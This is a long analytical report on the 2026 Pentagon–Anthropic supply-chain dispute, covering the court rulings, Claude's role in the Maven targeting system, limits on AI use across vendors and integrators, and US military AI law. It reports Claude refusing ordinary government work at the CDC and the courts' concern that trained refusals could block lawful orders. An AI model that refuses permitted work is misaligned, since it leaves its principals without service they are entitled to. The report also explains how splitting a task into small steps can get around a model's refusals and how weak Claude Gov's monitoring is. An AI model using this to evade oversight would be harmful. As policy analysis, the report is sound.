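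On this reasoning, a model can endanger soldiers even if its supplier plans no sabotage, because the supplier has trained it to refuse and nobody can predict exactly when it will. Katsas called this a "deeply sobering prospect", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). He and Rao had raised the same worry at the hearing in May, when Rao described the technology as "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority held that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance such risks.

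Michael was also concerned because, according to his court declaration, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" if it wanted an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, since the alternative was a ban with no exceptions, but a commander would have to wait for the company to respond.

The two courts described some of the same events very differently. Lin's ruling contains one example of Claude refusing government work, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security customers, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation while talking to a software vendor. Amodei then told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no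 objection, and nobody at the company tried to stop it. Both incidents support a general worry about reliability, but they are weak evidence that Claude would fail in combat.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she disagreed with the majority over the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence that Anthropic had acted maliciously. Kevin Frazier (2026) made a related criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, published on the legal site Lawfare. He objected that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

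The majority's reasoning is also hard to limit to Anthropic. Every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI says it has full discretion over the safety stack it runs for the Pentagon. If trained refusals make a model a supply chain risk, the Pentagon could exclude almost any of its AI suppliers, though it excluded only Anthropic, which would not sign.

### Refusal or criticism

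The government may end a relationship with a supplier that rejects an essential term, but it may not punish a supplier for its opinions. The First Amendment question therefore depended on why the government acted against Anthropic. Lin thought it was reacting to Anthropic's criticism in the press, while the D.C. Circuit thought it was reacting to the company's refusal to accept the contract term. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had drawn this distinction in March, arguing that punishing a company for declining to take part in something is not automatically punishing speech. It also cited Trump's and Hegseth's insults as evidence that speech was at least part of the reason.

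The timing gives each side some support. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal, and according to him, Anthropic could have avoided it by accepting the term. That suggests the refusal mattered most. However, the quarrel had been in the news since January, and the same two bans had caused no security alarm before then. Government lawyers also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude regardless of what contract it signed. Lin pointed out that signing would therefore not have removed the risk the lawyers said they feared.

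The breadth of the measures is better evidence of a wish to punish. A military planner might reasonably avoid a model that could refuse an order, but stopping a defence contractor from using Claude for payroll does nothing to protect a weapons system. The government never gave a security reason for that restriction.

### What each court allowed

A government that dislikes a vendor's limits can stop buying, bar the vendor from defence work, or pressure the vendor's other customers. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, pointed out that the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with one vendor through ordinary purchasing procedures but chose a rarely used security statute.

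| Government action | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to buy Claude | Allowed; the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and lawfully end contracts | Not in dispute |
| Barring Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and subcontracts | Unlawful under section 3252 | Lawful under section 4713 |
| Ordering all federal agencies to stop using its products | Unlawful retaliation | Not before the court |
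| Forbidding military contractors any business with it | Unlawful; the government conceded that no statute allowed it | Not before the court |

Both rulings can stand because they concern different orders under different laws. Lin could not review the section 4713 exclusion, and the D.C. Circuit did not have to decide whether she was right about the rest. The D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Anthropic out of Pentagon work even though Lin struck down the section 3252 designation. Her ruling protects the company's sales to civilian agencies and its ordinary business with defence contractors.

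The two courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile than their results. On due process, for example, Lin found no emergency that excused acting without warning, and cited a D.C. Circuit decision from earlier in August that had required advance notice for a Chinese company. Later in the week of Lin's ruling, the D.C. Circuit held that prompt notice and a chance to respond afterward were enough for Anthropic. The section 4713 procedure allows an agency to delay notice for urgent national security reasons, which explains some of the difference, though both rulings concerned the government's treatment of Anthropic.

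Just Security, a legal and policy site, offers a useful test for future cases that separates operational judgments about what to buy, where courts should defer to officials, from legal sanctions that pressure others not to deal with a company. By that test, the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors were sanctions. The section 4713 exclusion is harder to classify because it protects the Pentagon's own systems but also stops contractors from choosing Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work.

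Neither ruling is necessarily final. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the judges will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed against the March injunction, but both parties asked for a pause until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

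### What Anthropic lost

The Pentagon said in September that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in the Maven Smart System, as the BBC reported in early October. Lin had said from the start that the Pentagon could move to other suppliers as long as it did so lawfully, so this did not defy her.

Accounts differ on what happened to Anthropic's government contracts. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the March designation. Government lawyers later argued to Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. The lawyers may have meant civilian contracts, or the cancellations may have taken longer than the summary suggests.

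Anthropic's largest figures for its losses are forecasts. It told Lin that if the government restored all the measures, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue. Reuters reported that the company said the designation had already cost it billions. The Northern District of California ruling documents smaller losses. Before the March injunction, one partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them.

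Anthropic's sales elsewhere seem to have held up well. The government cited April and June reports of the company's revenue growth and rising valuation to argue that it had suffered no real stigma. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had already suspended most of the measures. That was sensible as a legal matter, but the figures are still encouraging for other vendors wondering whether they can afford to keep a limit, because the section 4713 exclusion remained in force throughout that period. They suggest that a lab with strong commercial sales can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, provided the courts protect the rest of its business.

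The government also remained interested in Anthropic's newest work. After the company announced its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity in April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it. NASA and the NSA had begun deploying the model, according to news reports at the time. The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, so one part of the department was apparently adopting an Anthropic model while another was removing Claude.

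### What contractors can still do with Claude

Contractors had to work out which uses of Claude were still safe. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department told the court in the California case that the section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon project. It said contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

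A company might build Claude into a logistics product for the Army with Anthropic as its subcontractor, use Claude to write code for a separate Navy system, and run a Claude chatbot for its retail customers. Hegseth's February post forbade all three. Under the Justice Department's reading of section 3252, only the Army product was forbidden. Lin struck down both the post and the section 3252 designation, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling still bars the Army product. The company can keep running the retail chatbot for now. Whether it can use Claude for the Navy code is less clear, because the Justice Department's assurance concerned section 3252 and the surviving exclusion rests on section 4713.

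A cautious company might give up all three uses to avoid the risk. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors after the September ruling to assess whether to eliminate Anthropic products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A vendor excluded only from defence work can therefore still lose other customers, even though a court has forbidden the government to order that result.

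### Whether other vendors gave up their limits

Rivals accepted weaker terms than Anthropic wanted, but the penalty may not be the reason. On 24 February, before he penalised anyone, Hegseth had said that other vendors did not share Anthropic's concerns. His January strategy had also made "any lawful use" the standard term for all vendors. Those that signed in March or April might have signed the same contracts if the Pentagon had let Anthropic's agreement lapse.

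OpenAI's behaviour is evidence against a strong deterrent effect. It published limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's post, and announced tougher surveillance terms on 2 March, the day before Hegseth signed the formal designation. But it did so while accepting "all lawful purposes", so it never tested whether the Pentagon would punish a vendor that refused. Google's reported deal in late April fits the deterrence explanation better. The deal covered the same two subjects in weaker language and gave Google no veto. By then, the D.C. Circuit had left Anthropic's exclusion in force. However, Google also still had the same commercial reasons to sell as before the dispute.

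The subjects of Anthropic's two bans therefore spread to other contracts. Anthropic also insisted on being able to enforce its bans, but none of the known agreements gives a vendor a clear right to stop a lawful use that the Pentagon wants. Showing that fear of the penalty caused this would require negotiating drafts from before and after 27 February in which a vendor dropped a limit it had previously asked for.

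Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the measures would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's risks, and trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, in a personal capacity. Support for the limits had spread among staff at rival labs, even where their employers had signed.

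The September ruling gives vendors a more concrete reason for caution than Hegseth's posts did, because a court has now approved the exclusion. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors more uncertain. A vendor that wants to keep a limit now has to plan for losing its Pentagon subcontracts as well as its direct contract. If its model reaches the military mainly through integrators, the subcontracts may be the larger loss.

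## Keeping limits in force inside battlefield software

Claude reached the US military mainly inside other companies' products. In late 2024 Anthropic joined Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer Claude to defence and intelligence agencies. According to the Northern District of California ruling, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, its national security version, through partners' platforms from March 2025. The best known is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the armed forces use to find and select targets.

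A limit that Anthropic set therefore had to pass through a cloud host, Palantir, the Pentagon staff who manage the platform and the command that uses it. Any of them could keep the limit, loosen it or make it irrelevant.

### Claude in the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System puts satellite images, radar, intercepted communications and other intelligence on one screen. The version that US Central Command used in 2024 drew on 179 sources of data. Yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue boxes mark friendly forces and places the military must not strike. Officers can approve or reject a target, rank it against others and send their decision straight to a weapons system. In a 2026 demonstration, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described selecting a target as a sequence of three mouse clicks.

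Computer vision reportedly raised the number of targets Maven could process in a day from fewer than 100 to about 1,000, and language models raised it to 5,000. Claude and other AI tools in the system proposed targets, ranked them by importance and helped match weapons to them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026).

Axios reported in February 2026 that the military had used Claude in its operation in Venezuela the month before. Claude's role there is not public. The Anthropic executive's question to a partner about how the military was using Claude in an overseas operation may have been about Venezuela, but the California ruling does not name the operation. The Pentagon later cited the question as a reason to distrust Anthropic. It is also unclear whether the executive had an ethical objection or wondered whether Claude could do the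 job. Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic's contract with the prime contractor "clearly permitted" the use.

President Trump ordered an end to the use of Claude on 27 February, the day before the Iran war began. The Pentagon kept using Claude during the phase-out. The Washington Post reported that Maven, then running on Claude, suggested, located and prioritised targets. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and reportedly 13,000 by 6 April.

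### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International reported that more than 150 people died, including at least 120 children. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the missile was probably a US-made Tomahawk. By June the Pentagon was investigating but had not publicly accepted responsibility. It is not known whether Claude played any part in choosing the school as a target.

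Amodei did not know how the military had used Claude, but he told Bloomberg that the use had not violated the company's policies, because "a human makes the final decision", and he thought that principle "was obeyed here". The Next Web fairly objected that he could not know whether anyone had obeyed the principle without knowing how the military used Claude. But he could say without inside knowledge that a strike approved by an officer would fall outside Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons, whatever Claude contributed.

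The ban therefore covers only a small part of what can go wrong in targeting. It requires a person to make the final decision, but it sets no standard for how accurate the model's suggestions must be or how long an officer must spend checking them. If Claude mistakenly suggested a school as a target and a tired officer approved it, the approval would not violate Anthropic's ban.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, warned that human approval could become a "rubber stamp" as targeting speeds up. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, raised a similar concern about Claude's role in the system: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"

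The pace of the strikes doesn't prove that the reviews were careless. If one officer had spent 30 minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets, the reviews would have taken 500 hours, or about 21 officers working around the clock for a day. Central Command could have found that many people, and planners may have checked many targets before the war. An investigator would need to know how long each reviewer took, what evidence they opened and how often they rejected a suggestion. Anthropic doesn't have those records, though the military may.

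### What survives at each layer

Refusals that a developer trains into a model apply more widely than other limits because every copy of that version has them, wherever it runs. The D.C. Circuit gave the example of Claude's refusal to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

Anthropic's monitoring is much weaker in Claude Gov than on its commercial service, where safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitor gives prompts a risk score but cannot block them, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. A run of high scores might reveal forbidden surveillance, but someone with access to the Pentagon's systems would have to notice it and decide to act.

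The usage policy also stayed in force with fewer restrictions. By January 2026, the version for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic had said on its public page about government exceptions that the ban on malicious cyber operations would stay. The two can be consistent if "malicious" excludes attacks that a government orders, but few readers of the page would have guessed that the policy allowed such attacks. The Northern District of California described the remaining limits as "purely contractual", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

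**Cloud host.** At this layer, cloud providers and the Pentagon also test each new Claude model before approving it. They use prompts that resemble real tasks and compare the model's answers with those of people and earlier baselines. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests and only responds to feedback. A test of whether a model works for a mission may not show whether it will help with mass surveillance, so a lab that cares about this should ask the Pentagon to test for it.

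A host can usually see how much computing power a customer uses, but it can't tell a targeting job from a logistics job of the same size unless it also reads the prompts.

As the integrator, Palantir can do more than the model's host to change the effect of a refusal, because it decides which data the model receives, which instructions accompany a request and where the answer goes. Suppose software asks a model to list every vehicle that stopped at a certain building last week, then passes the list to a separate tool that ranks targets. The model receives an ordinary data question and has no reason to refuse. This can happen even if the integrator doesn't intend to evade any limits, because dividing a job into small steps is normal software design.

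Contractual rights are also split among the lab, the platform vendors and the government. The Pentagon's platform partners had accepted Anthropic's two bans, so Anthropic would normally have had to complain to them about a violation. Project Maven's early leaders agreed that vendors would own their platforms and the government would own the configurations built on them. Those configurations could include the instructions that turn a model's answer into a proposed target, and a lab has no obvious right to inspect them.

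The staff who run a military platform control accounts, permissions and logs, and can add limits of their own. An official told DefenseScoop in September that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, did not let users build agents or connect the model to their inboxes. Those limits restrict daily work far more than Anthropic's two bans did. Platform staff are also best placed to detect a forbidden pattern across many users, if they have been told to look for it.

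**Command.** Officers know why they are making a request, so they can recognise a breach more easily than anyone else. But they answer to their superiors and to military law, and may never have read the vendor's policy. Reports of mistakes go up the chain of command. No published term required the Pentagon or Palantir to tell Anthropic about a harmful use of Claude, and Amodei's answer about Minab suggests that nobody had told the company.

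As a modest improvement, a lab could ask for a contract that provides for a reviewer with a security clearance, independent of the unit using the model. The reviewer would examine the risk scores every month and tell the lab only whether anyone had crossed an agreed limit. The lab would then learn of a breach before journalists did, without seeing secret prompts.

### Where the model runs

A lab's control over its model depends heavily on who operates the computers. OpenAI's Pentagon deal covers classified networks, but OpenAI says it runs the safety stack there, so a vendor can keep some control even when the work is secret. The second column below describes an arrangement like Claude's, in which the vendor hands over the model.

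| | Cloud where the vendor runs the controls | Classified network run by the customer or a partner | Disconnected device | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Stay, and the vendor can change them | Stay until the customer installs another version | Stay in the copy on the device | Stay until someone retrains the model |
| Blocking a request | The vendor's classifiers can do it | Needs a filter that the customer agrees to run | Needs a filter on the device | The user decides |
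| Seeing how people use it | The vendor, as far as the contract allows | The customer and cleared partners | Whoever holds the device, or collects its logs later | Whoever runs the model |
| Stopping a forbidden use | Block the request or close the account | Complain, end the contract or withhold new versions | The same, with little immediate effect | Sue over the licence |

Anthropic stressed in the appeals court that it had no access to Claude on classified networks, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. That lack of access was a good defence against the charge of sabotage, but it also meant that Anthropic could not stop a forbidden use as it happened.

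Giving up control also makes mistakes harder to fix. Suppose a lab discovers that its model sometimes labels ambulances as military trucks. In its own cloud, the lab could replace the model or add a warning that day. On a classified network, the replacement would have to pass the customer's tests first. The copy on a laptop at a remote base would keep making the mistake until someone brought an update. If the lab had released the weights publicly, it could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone install it.

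Armed forces have good reasons to want open-weight models. A unit can run one without a connection, and no supplier can withdraw it. Reports in 2025 described a "model hub" in Maven that offered versions of Meta's Llama as well as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Nvidia and Reflection, which both develop open models, were among the eight companies that agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

An integrator can also replace the lab's norms with military ones. In November 2024 the contractor Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 trained further on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and material meant to reflect the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. Integrators can therefore add rules about armed conflict after a model leaves the lab, but they and the customer choose which ones.

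Open weights help with one norm, outside testing. Researchers can examine the same base model the military started from, whereas almost nobody outside the government can test Claude Gov. The researchers' results may not hold after an integrator retrains the model, so the integrator would need to publish its own tests or share the new weights with an independent tester.

### How Microsoft enforced a limit

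A vendor can miss a breach of its terms even when it runs the cloud service involved. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Much of the data was in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms prohibited using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

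Microsoft had said in May that a review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. These recordings, however, were on Microsoft's servers. The company had the power to stop the surveillance but did not know about it, because it does not normally read what its customers store, for good privacy reasons.

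After the articles appeared, Microsoft hired an outside law firm to investigate. The review relied on Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages, and did not open the customer's files. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, which cut off a unit in the ministry from some cloud storage and AI services.

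Microsoft continued other work for Israel, and Smith said the decision did not affect its cybersecurity services there. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before the cut-off, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft had enforced its rule on its own service but could not stop the unit from doing the same thing with another provider.

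The cut-off was still a more precise response than ending every Israeli contract. It also depended on reporters finding sources willing to talk and on Microsoft having records to check. Anthropic would have had much less to examine after a similar story about Maven, because it only supplied the model for the Pentagon's systems.

### The military's case against supplier control

The controls a lab would use to enforce its limits could also restrict a commander during a battle. The government made this argument in its first court filing against Anthropic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Thayer (2026) made a more moderate version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court. He accepted that a company may criticise the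 government and decline its business, but said a vendor's control over lawful military uses creates "operational uncertainty".

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, turn this concern into a design. They define decision sovereignty as a state's control over six parts of an AI-supported decision:

- which kinds of output may inform which actions
- how the system divides tasks among models
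- which version of a model runs, and when it changes
- what the system refuses or sends to a higher authority
- the logs and other records
- final approval of any action

They argue that a supplier can weaken that control in five ways, even without bad intentions. It can build its own policies into the model, change the model through updates, threaten to withdraw it, or leave users unable to find out why it refused. Over time, officers may also adjust their expectations to what the product allows.

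Claude's deployment on classified networks fits only part of that list. Anthropic had built policies into the model, whose refusals could in principle have blocked a lawful order. But the company could not alter or switch off an installed copy, and missing records were mostly a problem for Anthropic, since only the Pentagon's side could see the prompts. The paper's concerns apply more strongly to OpenAI's arrangement, because OpenAI says it can update its classifiers while the military is using the model.

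Wei and Shu propose that commercial models should only analyse information, inside state-owned software. That software would choose the model, check its output against the state's rules and send difficult cases to a senior reviewer. It would also convert every model's answers into a common format, so that the military could replace one model with another. The military could keep a chosen version in place, return to an earlier one, or fall back on a reduced mode of operation if no suitable model were available. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

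The proposal is conceptual, and Wei and Shu report no experiments. It outlines a proprietary design called the Energetic Paradigm without disclosing how the internal methods work, so readers can't tell from the paper whether the checks would be reliable in combat.

Even so, the design would keep a limit much like Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons. No model output could trigger force by itself, and only authorised people could act on a recommendation. However, the state would own this rule and could repeal it. The logs would record the model, version, prompts, rules triggered, human interventions and outcomes, which is much of what an investigator would need after a strike like Minab.

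The same design would weaken refusals. If Claude declined to profile protesters, the state's software could send the request to another model. Claude's refusal would prevent the profiling only if every other available model also refused, or if the state had written the same limit into its own rules. A lab that supplies such a system should therefore try to get its limit into the state's rules.

American law may also discourage labs from keeping technical control. In her dissent, which CCIA quotes, Judge Henderson warned that under the D.C. Circuit's ruling a contractor becomes a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce" restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. A vendor that only writes a limit into a contract would then be less likely to be treated as a risk than one that can also enforce it.

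### Replacing Claude

When the dispute began, the Pentagon would have failed Wei and Shu's test. Anthropic said in its court complaint that Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems. The Washington Post reported that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready if Anthropic told them to stop using it. Tillipman concluded that vendors may not be able to use their right to terminate in national security work.

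Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic, and that Maven had done so "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster than ChatGPT or Claude. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

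In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said of Claude that "It's already been replaced" and that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar and Michael both had reasons to make the change sound easy, since Palantir sells Maven and Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic. No published test compares Maven's target suggestions before and after the change.

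If their accounts are right, the Pentagon had less to fear from losing Claude than its lawyers suggested, at least with several months to prepare. A sudden loss in the first week of the Iran war might have been far more disruptive. Because the replacement went smoothly, labs have less reason to expect that the quality of their models will protect their limits. Anthropic's two bans stopped applying to Maven when Claude was removed. Maven's limits now depend on the terms OpenAI and xAI agreed to and on whatever refusals their models still have.

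### NATO's version of Maven

Maven has also spread to American allies. NATO's communications agency completed its purchase of a version called MSS NATO from Palantir on 25 March 2025, and Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, planned to start using it within 30 days. The system includes large language models and other machine learning. In September 2025 Britain announced a partnership with Palantir on AI for military decisions and targeting, with opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years.

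There is no public evidence that NATO's purchase included any lab's limits on use. NATO has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot check which labs' usage policies apply, if any. If the system used Claude, contractual limits would most likely reach NATO through Palantir's agreement with Anthropic, unless NATO had negotiated separate terms. Trained refusals would come with the model whatever the contracts said.

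The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic applies to American procurement and doesn't by itself stop NATO from using Claude. But an ally that buys finished software may get only the models its integrator supports. If Palantir offered the same models to every customer, a dispute in Washington could change which models officers at NATO headquarters use without any decision by the alliance.

NATO's own AI strategy commits members to principles such as lawfulness, accountability, traceability and reliability. Wei and Shu suggest that allies could use different models as long as their systems shared ways to record where information came from, apply limits, keep logs and obtain human approval. One member could then forbid a use that another allowed and still exchange information with it. To write such rules into MSS NATO, the alliance would need control over the software around the models, and its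 members would have to agree on limits for shared operations.

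## Moving limits from contracts into military rules and law

A military rule or statute, unlike Anthropic's two bans, would have kept applying to Maven after the Pentagon replaced Claude. The Pentagon has had its own rules on autonomous weapons since 2012, and in 2026 Congress considered writing parts of them into the annual defence bill.

### The case for and against governing by contract

Tillipman calls the current American approach "regulation by contract" and objects that a contract binds only those who signed it. If vendors negotiate different limits on surveillance, the Pentagon can give the job to the vendor with the loosest limits, and the people under surveillance have no part in the negotiations.

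The public also rarely sees the whole agreement. OpenAI published only extracts, and Google's reported terms come from an unnamed source. The parties can change the terms quickly, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did in March. Those changes tightened the limits, but they could loosen them just as quickly without telling anyone. A vendor's dispute with the government can take months or years to resolve, which delays enforcement.

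Tillipman adds that the administration is rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation to remove many rules not required by statute. With fewer defaults, more depends on what each vendor can negotiate.

The best argument for contract limits is that they are available now. OpenAI announced its limit on bought personal data within three days of publishing the original terms. A Senate committee did not finish its draft rules on military AI until June, and they were still not law in early December. A contract can also be more specific than a statute that covers every weapon and office. It can require a vendor to run the model only in the cloud, or name the official who reviews flagged requests. Legislators may also accept weaker limits than a vendor would. The committee's draft was less specific about domestic surveillance than several competing Democratic bills, according to the Arms Control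 Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

This is a good argument for using contracts while Congress deliberates, but it doesn't answer the objection that other vendors can still accept weaker terms. Only a rule that binds the Pentagon itself can solve that problem. The Fourth Amendment and surveillance statutes already bind the government, whatever its contracts permit.

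If Congress forbade a use, it would no longer be lawful, so a single statute could narrow every contract that permits "any lawful use" without renegotiation. A contract that fixes the law at its signing date, as OpenAI says its own does, might not incorporate the new limit, but the Pentagon would still have to obey the statute.

### The Pentagon's own rules

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, predates both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Amodei defines a fully autonomous weapon in almost the same way. Anthropic refuses to supply its models for such weapons, but the directive allows them if they pass a review.

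The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve most of these weapons before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that protect a crewed ship or a base from sudden attack. The directive also requires realistic testing, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and displays that show operators what the system is doing.

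In February 2020 Mark Esper, then defense secretary, adopted five ethical principles for all the department's AI, whether or not it was part of a weapon. The principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceable AI uses methods and data that staff can understand and audit. Governable AI can be disengaged or deactivated if it behaves in ways people did not intend. The 2023 version of the directive applies these principles to AI in weapons.

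The principles have some connection to the technology industry. The Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory panel, drafted them while Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. But Esper adopted them months before OpenAI began selling access to its language models, so they can't derive from the usage policies that labs later wrote for such products.

Both documents are internal policy, so a defense secretary can rewrite them without asking Congress. The president's 90-day deadline for Hegseth to update the directive had passed by the end of September. A statute would set a minimum that every later version would have to meet.

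### What "appropriate" human judgment means

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government told a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in 2018 that the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. A person can exercise this judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without approving every shot or controlling the weapon by hand.

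A ship's defensive gun shows why the Pentagon wants this flexibility. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second and detected 6 kilometres away will arrive in 20 seconds. If several come at once, the crew can't examine each one, so an officer exercises judgment earlier, when deciding to put the gun in automatic mode. A drone searching a town for armoured vehicles may leave a person several minutes to check each target, but the directive doesn't settle whether someone must use that time.

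The directive also sets no minimum time for reviewing a target and no maximum number of weapons per operator. It requires an autonomous weapon to finish its engagements within a period and an area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators, or else to stop or ask an operator for further instructions. But it sets no limit in minutes or kilometres. The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. A single standard would be a mistake, because a rule strict enough for the drone could leave the ship defenceless. But Congress or the Pentagon could set different minimums for different kinds of weapon, which would at least let an investigator tell whether a unit had broken the rule.

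The directive covers weapon systems, so it appears to leave out much of what Maven does, as Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons did.

### The Senate committee's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. Congress passes a version of this bill every year, so it is a good place to include rules that might never get a vote of their own. The draft would put the directive's phrase about human judgment into law and require designs that let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

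According to the Arms Control Association, the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy. The committee's rules were meant to control weapons for which Anthropic would not supply its models.

**Supervision and termination.** Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if something fails. The system must also give them enough data to monitor it. These requirements are much easier to check than "appropriate" judgment, because a tester can send a stop command and see whether the weapon stops. But they may not achieve much if one person supervises 40 drones and doesn't notice that one of them has selected the wrong target.

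**Target-selection records.** Systems must keep records of the data and logic they use to select targets. After a strike like the one in Minab, these records could show investigators which images and reports led the software to suggest the building as a target. Recording the "logic" is harder when a language model is involved, as GSA concedes in its civilian AI clause. The military could still record the model's version, inputs and output, which would be enough to rerun the request and check whether the model made the same suggestion.

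**Testing.** The draft would put the directive's review process into law and specify criteria for testing. The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether weapons work in combat conditions, would have to ensure that systems work against "adaptive adversaries". Labs' red teams usually try to get a model to give harmful answers, but military testers would also need to find out whether an enemy could fool the system by painting a truck, jamming a sensor or feeding it false reports.

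The Pentagon would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in an incident repository. Reports of near misses are especially useful because there are no casualties to prompt an investigation. If an operator stops a drone just before it fires at an ambulance, other units with the same software need to know. They won't learn much if operators fear punishment for reporting, and the repository alone wouldn't remove that fear.

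**Nuclear weapons.** The draft forbids using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on 2 June. AI could still help plan a nuclear strike or advise the president that an enemy had launched one. The ban would mostly protect existing policy, since the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review promised to keep a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

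### Whether the draft came from the labs

Each of these rules resembles something the labs do, but the military or Congress usually had a similar rule first.

| Committee's rule | Nearest lab practice | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision and termination | Microsoft's draft code, which requires models to accept shutdown | Pentagon's 2020 principles; Microsoft published its draft three months after the committee's |
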